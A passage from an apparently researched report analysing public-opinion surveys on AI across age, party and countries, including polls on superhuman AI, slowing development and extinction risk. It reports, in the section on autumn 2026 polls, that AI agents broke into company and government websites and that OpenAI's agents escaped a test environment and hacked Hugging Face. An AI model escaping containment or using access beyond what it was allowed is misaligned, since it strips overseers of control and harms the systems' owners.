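Nearly all of the rise in concern among people over 30 had happened by August 2023. Concern among those aged 65 and over rose from 43 per cent in 2021 to 61 per cent in 2023 and was no higher in 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it has fallen by 12 percentage points since its peak. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group until 2025, but their concern is still growing, and their excitement has dropped from 25 per cent to 11 per cent.

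Figures for one age group are less certain than national ones. If about 500 of the people in the 2026 survey were under 30, the margin of error for that group would be at least 4 points, and the margin for a change since 2025 would be around 6 or 7. The latest rise of 8 points is probably real, since it slightly exceeds that margin. The rise of 24 points since 2021 is far too large to be due to chance.

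### Harm and good

Bentley University and Gallup have asked Americans every spring since 2023 whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. Their sample also comes from a randomly recruited panel. The table combines figures from *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) and earlier Gallup reports.

| Year | More harm (%) | Equal amounts (%) | More good (%) | More harm, ages 18–29 (%) |
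|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| 2024 | 31 | 56 | 13 | 27 |
| 2025 | 31 | 57 | 12 | 36 |
| 2026 | 39 | 52 | 9 | 47 |

Young people's views have reversed here, as they did in Pew's surveys. In 2023 they were 10 points less likely than the public as a whole to see more harm, and by 2026 they were 8 points more likely. The two organisations used different panels and questions, so the reversal is unlikely to be a quirk of either survey.

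Gallup also asked in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well, which measures whether people are impressed more directly than most survey questions do. The share saying AI was worse fell by 7 percentage points for driving a car, 6 for giving financial advice and 5 for giving medical advice. Most of that shift was to "about as well". The share saying AI was better hardly changed, except for a small rise on helping with homework. Americans as a whole were thus slightly more impressed by AI in 2026 than in 2023, but they didn't like it any more than before, and young adults came to see it as much more harmful.

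### My life

The third series used to be the hopeful one. Research!America, a group that promotes medical research, asks people to choose between the statement that AI has tremendous potential to bring advances that will improve "my life" and the statement that it presents significant risks to "my quality of life" through lost jobs, lost privacy or abuse of data. The group's *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026) reports that the share choosing the benefits has fallen from about 52 per cent to 43, while the share choosing the risks has risen from about 33 per cent to 49.

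The start of this change is unclear because the group's chart dates the first survey to the third quarter of 2020, but the note beneath the chart dates it to August 2023. If the earlier date is right, the series has a baseline from before ChatGPT; otherwise it starts after Pew's jump. The later surveys date from January 2024, 2025 and 2026. The share who were not sure also fell by at least 6 points, so some of the newly worried probably had no opinion before.

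In 2026, 60 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 chose the risks, the most of any age group, but only 37 per cent of those aged 25 to 34 did, the fewest. Pew and Gallup group everyone from 18 to 29 together, so their "young adults" may include two groups with rather different views. However, Research!America doesn't report how many people were in each age group, and a gap this odd needs confirming before anyone relies much on it.

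### Why the three series differ

By 2026, surveys had found that 52 per cent of Americans were mainly concerned about AI, 39 per cent thought it did more harm than good, and 43 per cent expected it to improve their lives. These figures don't conflict, because they come from different questions.

Whether a survey offers a middle answer makes the largest difference. Gallup offers "equal amounts", which sounds fair-minded, and at least half the sample has chosen it every year. Research!America has no such answer. Respondents could reasonably agree with both of its statements, but they have to choose one or say "not sure". Zhang and Dafoe cite a 2018 poll by Northeastern University and Gallup in which 77 per cent expected AI's effect on work and life to be positive and 23 per cent negative. These figures add up to 100, so nobody is in the middle. Zhang and Dafoe's own survey that year had a middle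 answer, and supporters of AI were a minority.

The answers also depend on what each survey asks about. Pew asks how people feel about AI spreading through daily life, while Gallup asks them to judge what AI does overall. A teacher could judge that AI does as much good as harm and still dread the next school year. Research!America asks about the respondent's own life, and Canadians in 1971 also expected less change in their own lives than in society. The Research!America question also lists three harms and no particular benefit, which may remind people of worries they had forgotten.

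Question wording can explain why the levels differ, but it explains the trends less well. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI fell by 9 points in Gallup's series, while concern in Pew's series fell by 1 point. According to Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), people over 30 accounted for most of the fall. Pew's older groups also became slightly less concerned that year, so both pollsters may have measured the same drop in concern, with Gallup's question being more sensitive to it. In 2026 the trends diverged again, and no difference in the questions obviously explains why. Gallup found more negative views in every age group, while Pew found less concern among people in their fifties and early sixties.

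The two better samples give similar figures for enthusiasm. In every year since 2023, between 9 and 13 per cent of Americans have said they are mainly excited about AI or see more good than harm in it.

### ChatGPT and familiarity

Concern rose suddenly in every age group by August 2023. Since then it has changed more slowly, rising among the young and falling among some older people. Any explanation has to account for both changes.

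ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, is the obvious candidate for the first. Concern was still at 38 per cent when Pew surveyed Americans two weeks later, so the release alone had not alarmed people. The cause must have been something in the following eight months. In that time OpenAI launched the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023, AI researchers issued well-publicised warnings that spring, and millions of people tried ChatGPT for themselves.

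Trying ChatGPT cannot have been the main cause of the 14-point rise in the share of adults mainly concerned about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of adults had used ChatGPT in 2023. If only users had changed their minds, more than three-quarters of them would have had to become mainly concerned to produce that rise. Use then climbed to 44 per cent by early 2026, while national concern stayed where it was. The rise more likely came from what people read and heard about AI than from their own use of it.

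Research!America suggests that people become more worried about AI as they learn more about it. Pew's figures allow a rough test, because it asked people in both 2022 and 2023 how much they had heard about AI. Pew Research Center's *Survey question wording and topline* (2023) shows that the share who had heard a lot rose from 26 to 33 per cent, and the share who had heard nothing fell from 15 to 10 per cent. But people who had heard a lot were less concerned than the rest. If each group had kept its 2022 level of concern and only the sizes of the groups had changed, national concern would have fallen by about one percentage point.

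Overall concern about AI rose because concern grew both among people who had heard a lot about it and among those who had heard a little. According to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023), it rose from 31 to 47 per cent in the first group and from 39 to 58 per cent in the second. Simply having heard of AI was not enough to worry people. The figures fit either of two explanations. What people were hearing may have been worse in 2023 than before, or those who started paying attention that year may have been more anxious by temperament.

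Gallup also found different patterns when comparing people and when comparing years. In 2024, Americans who said they knew more about AI were generally less worried about it. Over the next two years, the share calling themselves knowledgeable rose from 64 to 70 per cent, and the public became more negative about AI. The first result would support a company's plan to win people over by teaching them about AI, but the second would undercut it.

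### Jobs and young adults

Worry about work is the most natural explanation for the continuing rise among the young. People under 30 are looking for their first jobs or have just started them. In Gallup's surveys, the share of this group who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62 to 75 per cent between 2025 and 2026, and the share who saw more harm than good in AI rose by 11 points. Pew's question about jobs shows a similar rise among the young since 2024.

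The timing fits, but young adults' trust in businesses also fell over the same period. The share of under-30s with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 per cent, and the share with none rose from 29 to 41. Young adults may have worried about jobs first and then come to distrust the companies, or they may have turned against AI generally and then answered every question about it more negatively. Research!America notes that its youngest respondents were also the most likely to name climate change as the country's leading health issue, and suggests that they may dislike the energy and water that AI data centres use.

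The share of Gallup's 45-to-59-year-olds who expected job losses rose by 9 points in the same year, to 84 per cent, which was higher than among the young. Yet Pew's nearest age group became, if anything, less concerned about AI. Expecting AI to destroy jobs evidently doesn't determine how people feel about it. Perhaps people near retirement foresee the losses but don't expect to be affected, which would be a case of the society-self gap.

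### Party

Party politics could also explain some of these changes. Voters often form their views on unfamiliar subjects by following signals from their party's leaders, which political scientists call party cues. In 2021, 45 per cent of Republicans and 31 per cent of Democrats were mainly concerned about AI. Anderson and Bishop (2025), in *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, show that this gap has since closed. The share of Democrats rose to 46 per cent in 2023 and 51 per cent in 2025, while the share of Republicans fell from 59 per cent in 2023 to 50 per cent in 2025.

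The Republican figure for 2023 was therefore about 59 per cent. In the two years of the large jump, concern rose by about 14 points among Republicans and 15 among Democrats. Party cues would be unlikely to move both parties equally, so the jump needs another explanation. The gap closed after 2023, when Republicans became less concerned and Democrats somewhat more.

Americans' confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively shifted with the change of president from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025. Gottfried and colleagues found that between 2024 and 2026 the share of Democrats with little or no such confidence rose from 54 to 74 per cent, while the share of Republicans fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Good Morning America (2026), the breakfast programme, suggested that each party may simply trust its own president more. Concern about AI in daily life may have shifted for a similar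 reason, but the published party figures skip 2024, so Republicans' concern could have fallen before Trump took office. Gallup's surveys also suggest that Republicans did not simply become more reassured about AI, since their trust in businesses to use it responsibly fell from 41 to 35 per cent between 2025 and 2026, more than any other political group's.

Age and party are hard to separate because young Americans lean Democratic. Between 2023 and 2025, concern in Pew's surveys rose by 5 points among both people under 30 and Democrats, and these may largely be the same people. The change of president is the better explanation if concern has grown only among young Democrats, but jobs look more likely if it has grown as much among young Republicans. Pew's published tables don't show which happened, because they divide people by age or by party but not by both. Even a combined breakdown would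 not fully separate the two explanations, since a young Democrat in 2025 faced a new president and a new job market in the same few months. A better test would follow the same people from year to year and record who had looked for work and failed to find it.

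## Surveys outside the United States

In 2025, 50 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. This 34-point gap is more than twice the size of the 2023 jump in American concern. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the 2025 figures, which come from a question Pew asked in the United States and 24 other countries. Outside the United States, Pew interviewed 28,333 adults between January and April 2025, by telephone in most of the richer countries and face to face in ten others, so people without internet access could take part.

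The table shows the countries at each end, with Indonesia and Japan for comparison.

| Country | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 38 | 10 | 1 |
| Italy | 50 | 37 | 12 | 2 |
| Australia | 49 | 38 | 13 | 0 |
| Brazil | 48 | 37 | 10 | 5 |
| Greece | 47 | 39 | 10 | 3 |
| Indonesia | 32 | 49 | 14 | 5 |
| Japan | 28 | 55 | 16 | 1 |
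| Nigeria | 24 | 36 | 20 | 20 |
| Israel | 21 | 34 | 29 | 16 |
| India | 19 | 39 | 16 | 26 |
| South Korea | 16 | 61 | 22 | 1 |

Americans were among the most worried people in the 25 countries surveyed, but no country had a majority who were mainly excited about AI. Mainly excited people outnumbered mainly concerned people only in Israel and South Korea, and even in Israel they were under a third of the public. Few South Koreans were mainly concerned, but most said they were equally concerned and excited.

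Survey methods cannot explain much of the differences in concern between countries. Americans mostly answer Pew's surveys online, and people might be politer about new technology when talking to an interviewer. But Italians answered by telephone and Brazilians face to face, and both were about as concerned as Americans.

India's low concern is of a different kind from South Korea's. A quarter of Indians gave no answer, 35 per cent said they had heard nothing at all about AI, and only 14 per cent had heard a lot. Many Indians probably knew too little about AI to admire it or to be aware of what it might do to ordinary people.

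### Excited and nervous at once

Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, while the polling company Ipsos asks whether they agree with separate statements about products and services that use AI. *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives the Ipsos results since 2022. In 2025, Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. It found that 59 per cent saw more benefits than drawbacks in these products, up from 55 per cent in 2024, and that 52 per cent said the products made them nervous.

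The two figures add up to 111 per cent, so at least 11 per cent of respondents must have agreed with both statements. If the two opinions were independent, like the two dimensions Lee found in 1963, about 31 per cent would have agreed with both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) confirms that many people feel both excited and nervous.

Nervousness about AI rose from 39 per cent in the 2022 edition of the Ipsos survey to 52 per cent in 2023, while the share seeing more benefits than drawbacks barely changed that year. Nervousness has stayed within two points of the 2023 figure since. Ipsos attributes the shift to the arrival of ChatGPT. American concern jumped at about the same time, which makes a purely American cause, such as party politics, less likely.

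The rise in optimism in 2025 is less certain. Ipsos changes its list of countries from year to year, and Stanford HAI's figures for 2025 include Chinese data that may not appear in Ipsos's own reports. If each country counts equally, adding one very enthusiastic country to thirty others raises the average by little more than a point, so China alone cannot explain a rise of four points. But the rise doesn't seem to have lasted. In 17 of the 28 countries surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI (Ipsos, 2026).

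The 2026 edition also shows how the regions differ.

| Region | Excited (%) | Nervous (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64 | 52 |
| Latin America | 56 | 47 |
| Europe | 39 | 50 |
| North America | 29 | 65 |

People in Asia and the Pacific were far more excited about AI than Europeans and no less nervous, so their greater enthusiasm doesn't seem to come from a lack of worry. Attitudes in individual countries can also change quickly. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only 2.

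People in China and Indonesia were the most excited about AI in 2025, and fewer than half in either country were nervous about it. By contrast, Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* found that Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, though it noted similar pessimism across the English-speaking world.

### Australia and the Public First survey

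Many Australians were already worried about AI in 2024, and the share has grown since. *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), from the Lowy Institute, a foreign-policy research centre in Sydney, reports that the share of Australians who said AI's risks to society outweigh its potential benefits rose from 52 per cent in 2024 to 64 per cent in 2026. The share who said the opposite fell from 45 to 34 per cent. The change was similar across ages, incomes and levels of education.

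A 12-point rise would be too large to be chance even if Lowy had surveyed only 1,000 people each time. The lack of a middle answer doesn't explain the rise, because the 2024 question had none either. Pew's figure for concern among Americans hardly changed over those two years. With only two readings, nobody can tell whether Australian opinion shifted gradually or all at once.

In 2026 the British research firm Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. GZERO Media (2026), an American news outlet, reports that just over a third ranked the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between great powers. That is high for a subject few pollsters asked about ten years ago. If respondents chose from a list, though, seeing AI on it will have prompted some of them to pick it.

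Public First also asked whether AI would make society better or worse. Americans and Canadians gave the most negative answers on balance, followed by the French, the British and the Germans. Nigerians gave the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. But more than 90 per cent of all respondents expected AI to transform the world, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*.

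Young Britons, like young Americans, have become less positive about AI, but they started out much more positive. According to The Next Web, a technology news site, the share of British 18-to-24-year-olds with positive feelings exceeded the share with negative ones by 62 percentage points in 2023 and by 46 in 2026.

### Who answers online surveys

Ipsos and Public First both found that people in much of Asia and in poorer countries were keener on AI. Part of the difference may come from the samples. Where many people lack good internet access, volunteers for online surveys tend to be educated city dwellers, and Pew's data suggest that this would make opinion look more favourable to AI than it is. In many countries, people with less education were more concerned about AI, and those online almost constantly were more excited. In Greece, 20 per cent of near-constant users were mainly concerned,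 compared with 52 per cent of everyone else.

An online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG shows how much online samples might distort results. More than 80 per cent of the employees surveyed in India and Nigeria said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. Stanford HAI points out that the Nigerian respondents were unusually urban and educated, and that data on whole populations show more use of AI in richer countries. In Pew's face-to-face interviews, fewer than half of Indian adults said they had heard even a little about AI.

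Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that people in emerging economies were still more trusting and positive when compared with people of similar age and education in other countries. A surplus of young graduates therefore cannot fully explain the difference. But the Nigerian graduates who join an online panel may still be keener on technology than those who don't.

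Surveys of the same country can give different impressions. Brazilians were among the most positive people in Public First's survey, but in Pew's they were as worried as Americans. Indonesians were among the most excited in Ipsos's survey, but only 14 per cent told Pew that they were mainly excited, slightly below the 25-country median of 16 per cent.

Question wording could also explain some of these contradictions, since people in some countries may be more willing than others to agree with any statement a pollster shows them. According to Stanford HAI's online summary, agreement with Ipsos's statements was very high in Indonesia and among the lowest in Japan. Pew's question doesn't ask people to agree with a statement, and respondents in the two countries answered it similarly. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, and nobody has separated the effects of the wording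 from those of the samples.

### Income and economic growth

GZERO Media says that optimism in developing countries is often linked to the hope that AI will bring growth and opportunity. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, on the 2025 survey, similarly says that excitement "seems tied to economic outlooks". Neither shows that economic growth causes enthusiasm for AI. Expecting AI to help the economy is already a favourable opinion of AI, so it is not surprising that people who expect this are also optimistic about AI.

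Pew found that awareness of AI tended to be higher in richer countries. The correlation between a country's income per head and the share of its people who had heard a lot about AI was 0.81, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Pew does not report a correlation between income and excitement, but its figures allow a rough comparison between the nine middle-income and sixteen high-income countries, as classified by the World Bank.

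| Median share who were | Nine middle-income countries (%) | Sixteen high-income countries (%) |
|---|---|---|
| More excited | 16 | 15.5 |
| More concerned | 31 | 36 |
| Not answering | 10 | 2 |

People in the poorer countries were no more excited than people in the richer ones. They were a little less concerned, but they were also more likely to give no answer, so part of that small difference may reflect people who knew too little about AI to have a view. The comparison omits China and most of Southeast Asia, where Ipsos found the greatest enthusiasm, so something particular to those countries could still explain the enthusiasm there.

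The idea that economic growth, as opposed to income, affects attitudes toward AI remains conjecture. Japan and Italy have both had slow-growing economies for decades, but 28 per cent of Japanese and 50 per cent of Italians were mainly concerned about AI, so slow growth doesn't always make people worried about it.

### Age

Adults under 35 were less concerned than those aged 50 and over in most of the countries Pew surveyed, but this gap is too small for the age of a country's population to explain the differences in concern between countries. In Britain the gap was 15 points. If a fifth of the British population moved from the older group to the younger one and took on its opinions, national concern would fall by about 3 points (0.2 × 15), from 39 to 36 per cent, which is still more than twice the level in South Korea.

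South Korea and Japan have some of the oldest populations in the world, but both are less worried about AI than most countries. Pew reports no significant difference in concern between young and old in six countries, including South Korea, India, Indonesia and Nigeria. Age explains a good deal about who worries within Greece, where 59 per cent of older adults were mainly concerned compared with 18 per cent of younger ones, but little about why Greeks and South Koreans differ.

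### Trust in government

People may be more relaxed about AI if they expect their government to control it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a comparison in which support for AI was 84.5 per cent in India, 82.7 per cent in Singapore and 43.4 per cent in France. According to the review, researchers often link high support to trust in institutions and optimism about technology. Ipsos's 2025 figures look similar at first sight, with 81 per cent of Singaporeans trusting their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 31 per cent of Americans.

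The evidence for this explanation is modest, but stronger than the evidence for the others. In 19 of the 25 countries, people who were mainly excited about AI were more likely than those who were mainly concerned to trust their own country to regulate it effectively. In Greece, 51 per cent of the excited group trusted their country to do this, compared with 16 per cent of the concerned group.

The same relationship appears between countries, but more weakly. In Pew's published percentages, the correlation between the share of people who trust their own country to regulate AI and the share who are mainly concerned about AI is about −0.5, so differences in trust could account for roughly a quarter of the variation in concern. The correlation between trust and being mainly excited is about 0.4, and falls to 0.3 without Israel. Australia and Canada are clear exceptions. About two-thirds of people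 in each trust their country to regulate AI, but nearly half are mainly concerned. In Japan, only 41 per cent have that trust, yet few people are mainly concerned.

The influence could also run the other way, since somebody who thinks AI is mostly harmless has little reason to doubt that the government can handle it. Countries' levels of trust are also uncertain. In Argentina, 61 per cent of people trusted their government to regulate AI in Ipsos's survey and 33 per cent in Pew's. In Hungary, Ipsos found 33 per cent and Pew 56 per cent.

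## Surveys about machines that surpass humans or escape their control

In 1950 Turing predicted that people would one day speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted, and American pollsters now do. In January 2023 Monmouth University (2023) telephoned 805 adults, described AI to them as "computers being able to think for themselves", and asked whether such machines would help or hurt jobs and the economy. Only 9 per cent said that it depended or that they didn't know, the same share as in 2015. This suggests that few people objected to the idea of machines thinking.

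People can accept an interviewer's phrase without believing it. Another of Monmouth's questions began "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence", which implied that thinking machines were still hypothetical. The Canadian researchers of 1971 asked people directly, and 14 per cent agreed that computers can think the way humans can. Recent pollsters have mostly asked what machines will be able to do and what they will do to people. Turing was right about how pollsters would talk, but their results don't show whether most people now believe that machines think.

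When another company asked Monmouth's hypothetical question in 1987, 20 per cent of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm and 39 per cent thought the reverse. By 2023, the share expecting more good had fallen to 9 per cent, while the share expecting more harm was little changed at 41 per cent. The share expecting equal amounts of good and harm grew from 29 to 46 per cent.

People can also be impressed by what a machine does without thinking it has a mind like theirs. Researchers at Stony Brook University surveyed American adults in 2021 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The university's *What Does the American Public Really Think of AI?* (2024) reports that people had become more confident in AI's capabilities and more opposed to giving advanced AI human rights. This opposition is only indirect evidence of what people believe about AI minds, since someone could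 believe that a machine thinks and still oppose giving it human rights.

### Expecting superhuman AI and wanting it

Superhuman AI, which pollsters often call superintelligence, means AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental work. In April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,444 American adults online and estimated that 67 per cent of the public thought AI was at least moderately likely to eventually become more intelligent than people, while 15 per cent thought it not at all likely. Women were more doubtful than men but also more in favour of pausing AI research, so people who doubt that AI will surpass humans aren't necessarily less worried about it.

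This question set no date, so someone who expects superhuman AI in 2030 could give the same answer as someone who expects it in 2300. Turing himself allowed up to a thousand years. YouGov's repeated question about whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence also sets no date. It is one of the few long-running series that Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* found.

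Far fewer people seem to want superhuman AI than expect it. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reports on a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans in September 2023, in which 63 per cent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours a cautious approach to AI, paid for the poll.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should decide how superhuman AI develops. Their top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, and the companies building AI came fourth. One in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. People who knew more about what AI can currently do were more likely to recognise the risks of advanced AI and to support stronger regulation, which is evidence against the idea that familiarity with AI makes people overlook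 its dangers.

This institute is not a neutral sponsor either. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems. That May, its director of US policy said that public opinion was "consistent with the need to take action" (Gizmodo, *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds*).

### Speed, and the polls of autumn 2026

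By autumn 2026 Americans had a good deal of alarming news about AI to react to. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) recounts that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had broken into the websites of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. In July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, where developers share AI software. In September a researcher quit Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on American AI companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI endorsed his proposal.

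Several polls followed within weeks. Public First questioned 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Reuters and Ipsos polled 1,277 adults online over four days ending on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69 per cent of those respondents had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. The Associated Press (AP) and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, conducted their poll from 24 to 28 September. CNBC's pollsters questioned 1,000 registered voters from 14 to 18 October, according to UA.News' *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*.

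Three older polls show what people thought before these events. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) covers a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* covers a 2025 poll by Axios and Harris. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* covers a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters.

| Poll | Choice offered | Slower course (%) | Other answers (%) |
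|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | Slow AI down or speed it up | 72 | 8 speed up |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Get AI right even if slower, or advance rapidly despite errors | 77 | 23 advance rapidly |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | about 80 | about 20 advance rapidly |
| Politico, September 2026 | Pause to reduce risks, or continue for the benefits | 48 | 31 continue |
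| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI down would be a good thing or a bad thing | 55 | 13 bad thing |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast, about right or too slow | 64 | 27 about right, 8 too slow |
| CNBC, October 2026 | Pause until Congress adopts safety rules, or continue so as not to fall behind China | 52 | 32 continue |

The slower course won every time, but the margin depended on how the pollster described it. About eight in ten preferred care to haste, an easy choice because few people want mistakes, but only about half supported a pause. Fox and CNBC both mentioned China, so that can't explain the difference between their results. The obvious explanation is that the voters Fox polled could choose care without stopping anything. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), on a poll it published on 18 September, similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI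 development but not stop it.

Politico's pause option also combined two ideas. Cumhuriyet's Turkish report, *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, gives a fuller version of the option, that AI is already good enough and that developers should pause to reduce the risks. Someone who thought AI was dangerous but not yet very good would have had trouble answering.

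This preference for going slowly was already strong in 2023 and 2025, so the break-ins did not create it. It is hard to tell whether they strengthened it, because the pollsters changed the question each time. In a better comparison, from Reuters and Ipsos, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. If both samples were about the same size, chance could produce a change of nearly 4 points, so a month of dire warnings may have changed few people's minds.

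The sponsors also influenced the results less than one might suspect. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 62 per cent were mostly or somewhat concerned about AI and 21 per cent were excited. A few weeks later Pew, which had no campaign to support, found 52 per cent concerned and 10 per cent excited, with most of the rest giving a middle answer. Among people who took a side, concern was lower in the institute's poll (75 per cent) than in Pew's (84 per cent).

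A sponsor has more influence over which questions people answer. The institute also reported that 86 per cent believed AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event. Even an AI enthusiast might agree with that, because it only means such an event is possible.

### Human control and other risks

About eight in ten adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Few people would oppose this goal, so the figure is informative mainly because respondents rated some other goals lower. According to the Associated Press' *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), only about half gave the same rating to promoting technological innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Protecting the country's workforce scored about as high as human control. The public thus gives roughly equal weight to Turing's prediction that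 machines would take control and Wiener's warning about workers.

Among Democrats, 76 per cent said that AI was developing too fast, compared with 54 per cent of Republicans. The figure was 70 per cent among people under 30 and 60 per cent among people aged 60 and over.

ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about each possible consequence separately. The respondents came from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel, a probability sample, and answered between 9 and 13 October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* gives a margin of error of 2 points, or 2.8 for several questions that only half the sample answered. The poll followed a White House meeting on 29 September at which technology executives signed a voluntary agreement to police themselves. The table shows results from ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose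 more data centers* (2026) and the full release.

| Possible harm | High risk (%) | Possible benefit | Big chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking secure computer systems | 73 | Making everyday tasks easier | 34 |
| Eliminating many jobs | 65 | US dominance in AI technology | 30 |
| People losing the ability to make decisions without AI | 62 | Making people more productive | 20 |
| Increasing economic inequality | 54 | Creating many new jobs | 13 |
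| Human extinction | 33 | | |

For four of the five harms, more Americans saw a high risk than saw a big chance of any benefit. They were asked about the harms directly, so they could hardly have overlooked them. But they were also asked about the benefits, and most were unimpressed even by the claim that AI would make people more productive.

Hacking came first in ABC's poll, as one might expect after the summer's break-ins, but people had similar fears before then. The research group AI Impacts lists a 2022 poll in which 78 per cent were concerned about malicious uses of AI. That poll was about people misusing the technology, whereas ABC's respondents judged the risk of AI hacking secure systems.

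Democrats and Republicans differed little on some of these questions and a lot on others. 68 per cent of Democrats and 55 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of people losing the ability to decide for themselves. The figures were 66 and 36 per cent for inequality, and 40 and 24 per cent for extinction. Overall, 57 per cent of respondents called AI bad for society, though fewer called it bad for themselves.

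### Extinction questions since 2015

A third of Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI, but worry about it was already common before ChatGPT existed. In 2015, 44 per cent told Monmouth they were very or somewhat worried that machines with AI "could eventually pose a threat to the existence of the human race". By January 2023 the share was 55 per cent. The 2023 poll had a margin of error of 5.7 points, and even if the 2015 poll was equally imprecise, chance would rarely produce a rise of 11 points. Worry about jobs was already widespread in 2015 and did not rise over the same period.

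Later pollsters used other wordings. YouGov asked about extinction twice in April 2023. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,415 adults that May (reported in Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say*, 2023). YouGov surveyed 1,110 adults in late 2024 (summarised by MarketingProfs) and 1,770 for Yahoo in October 2025 (described in Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things*). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, and Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* presents the results.

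| Poll | What people said | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, April 2015 | Worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 44 |
| Monmouth, January 2023 | The same | 55 |
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 46 |
| YouGov, April 2023 | AI is somewhat or very likely to end the human race | 44 |
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22 |
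| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9 |
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023 | AI could threaten civilisation | 61 |
| AI Policy Institute, July 2023 | AI could eventually threaten the human race | about 75 |
| YouGov, November–December 2024 | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36 |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53 |
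| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27 |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63 |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33 |

The polls in this table used different questions, and the wording accounts for far more of the variation than the date. Reading the table as a trend would therefore give the false impression that public fear doubled between June and September 2026 and then halved by October. Only comparisons between identical questions are much use for measuring change. Monmouth's figure rose before 2023, and YouGov's had fallen by 10 points by the end of 2024. A later YouGov release reports that concern has increased again since March 2025.

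The three polls from April 2023 best show the effect of wording, because opinion had little time to change between them. Almost half the public was "concerned" about extinction or thought it "likely", but only 9 per cent thought it at least moderately likely within ten years. The time limit explains much of this difference. YouGov also asked about humanity ending within a decade from any cause, and only 18 per cent of respondents thought that likely, so few can have expected AI to cause it that soon.

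Rethink Priorities points out that people may say they are concerned because they think extinction is probable, because it would be terrible, or because it makes them anxious. Only anxiety would affect their daily lives, and 72 per cent of the public told Rethink Priorities that they worried about AI's negative effects a little or not at all. The term "high risk" is also ambiguous. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, estimated in September 2026 that AI had more than a 10 per cent chance of wiping out humanity within a decade. Someone who put the chance at 15 per cent could truthfully call extinction unlikely, a moderate risk or a high risk, depending on which answers the pollster offered. None of the questions in the table asked for a numerical probability, so the results can't show how many Americans share Hubinger's view.

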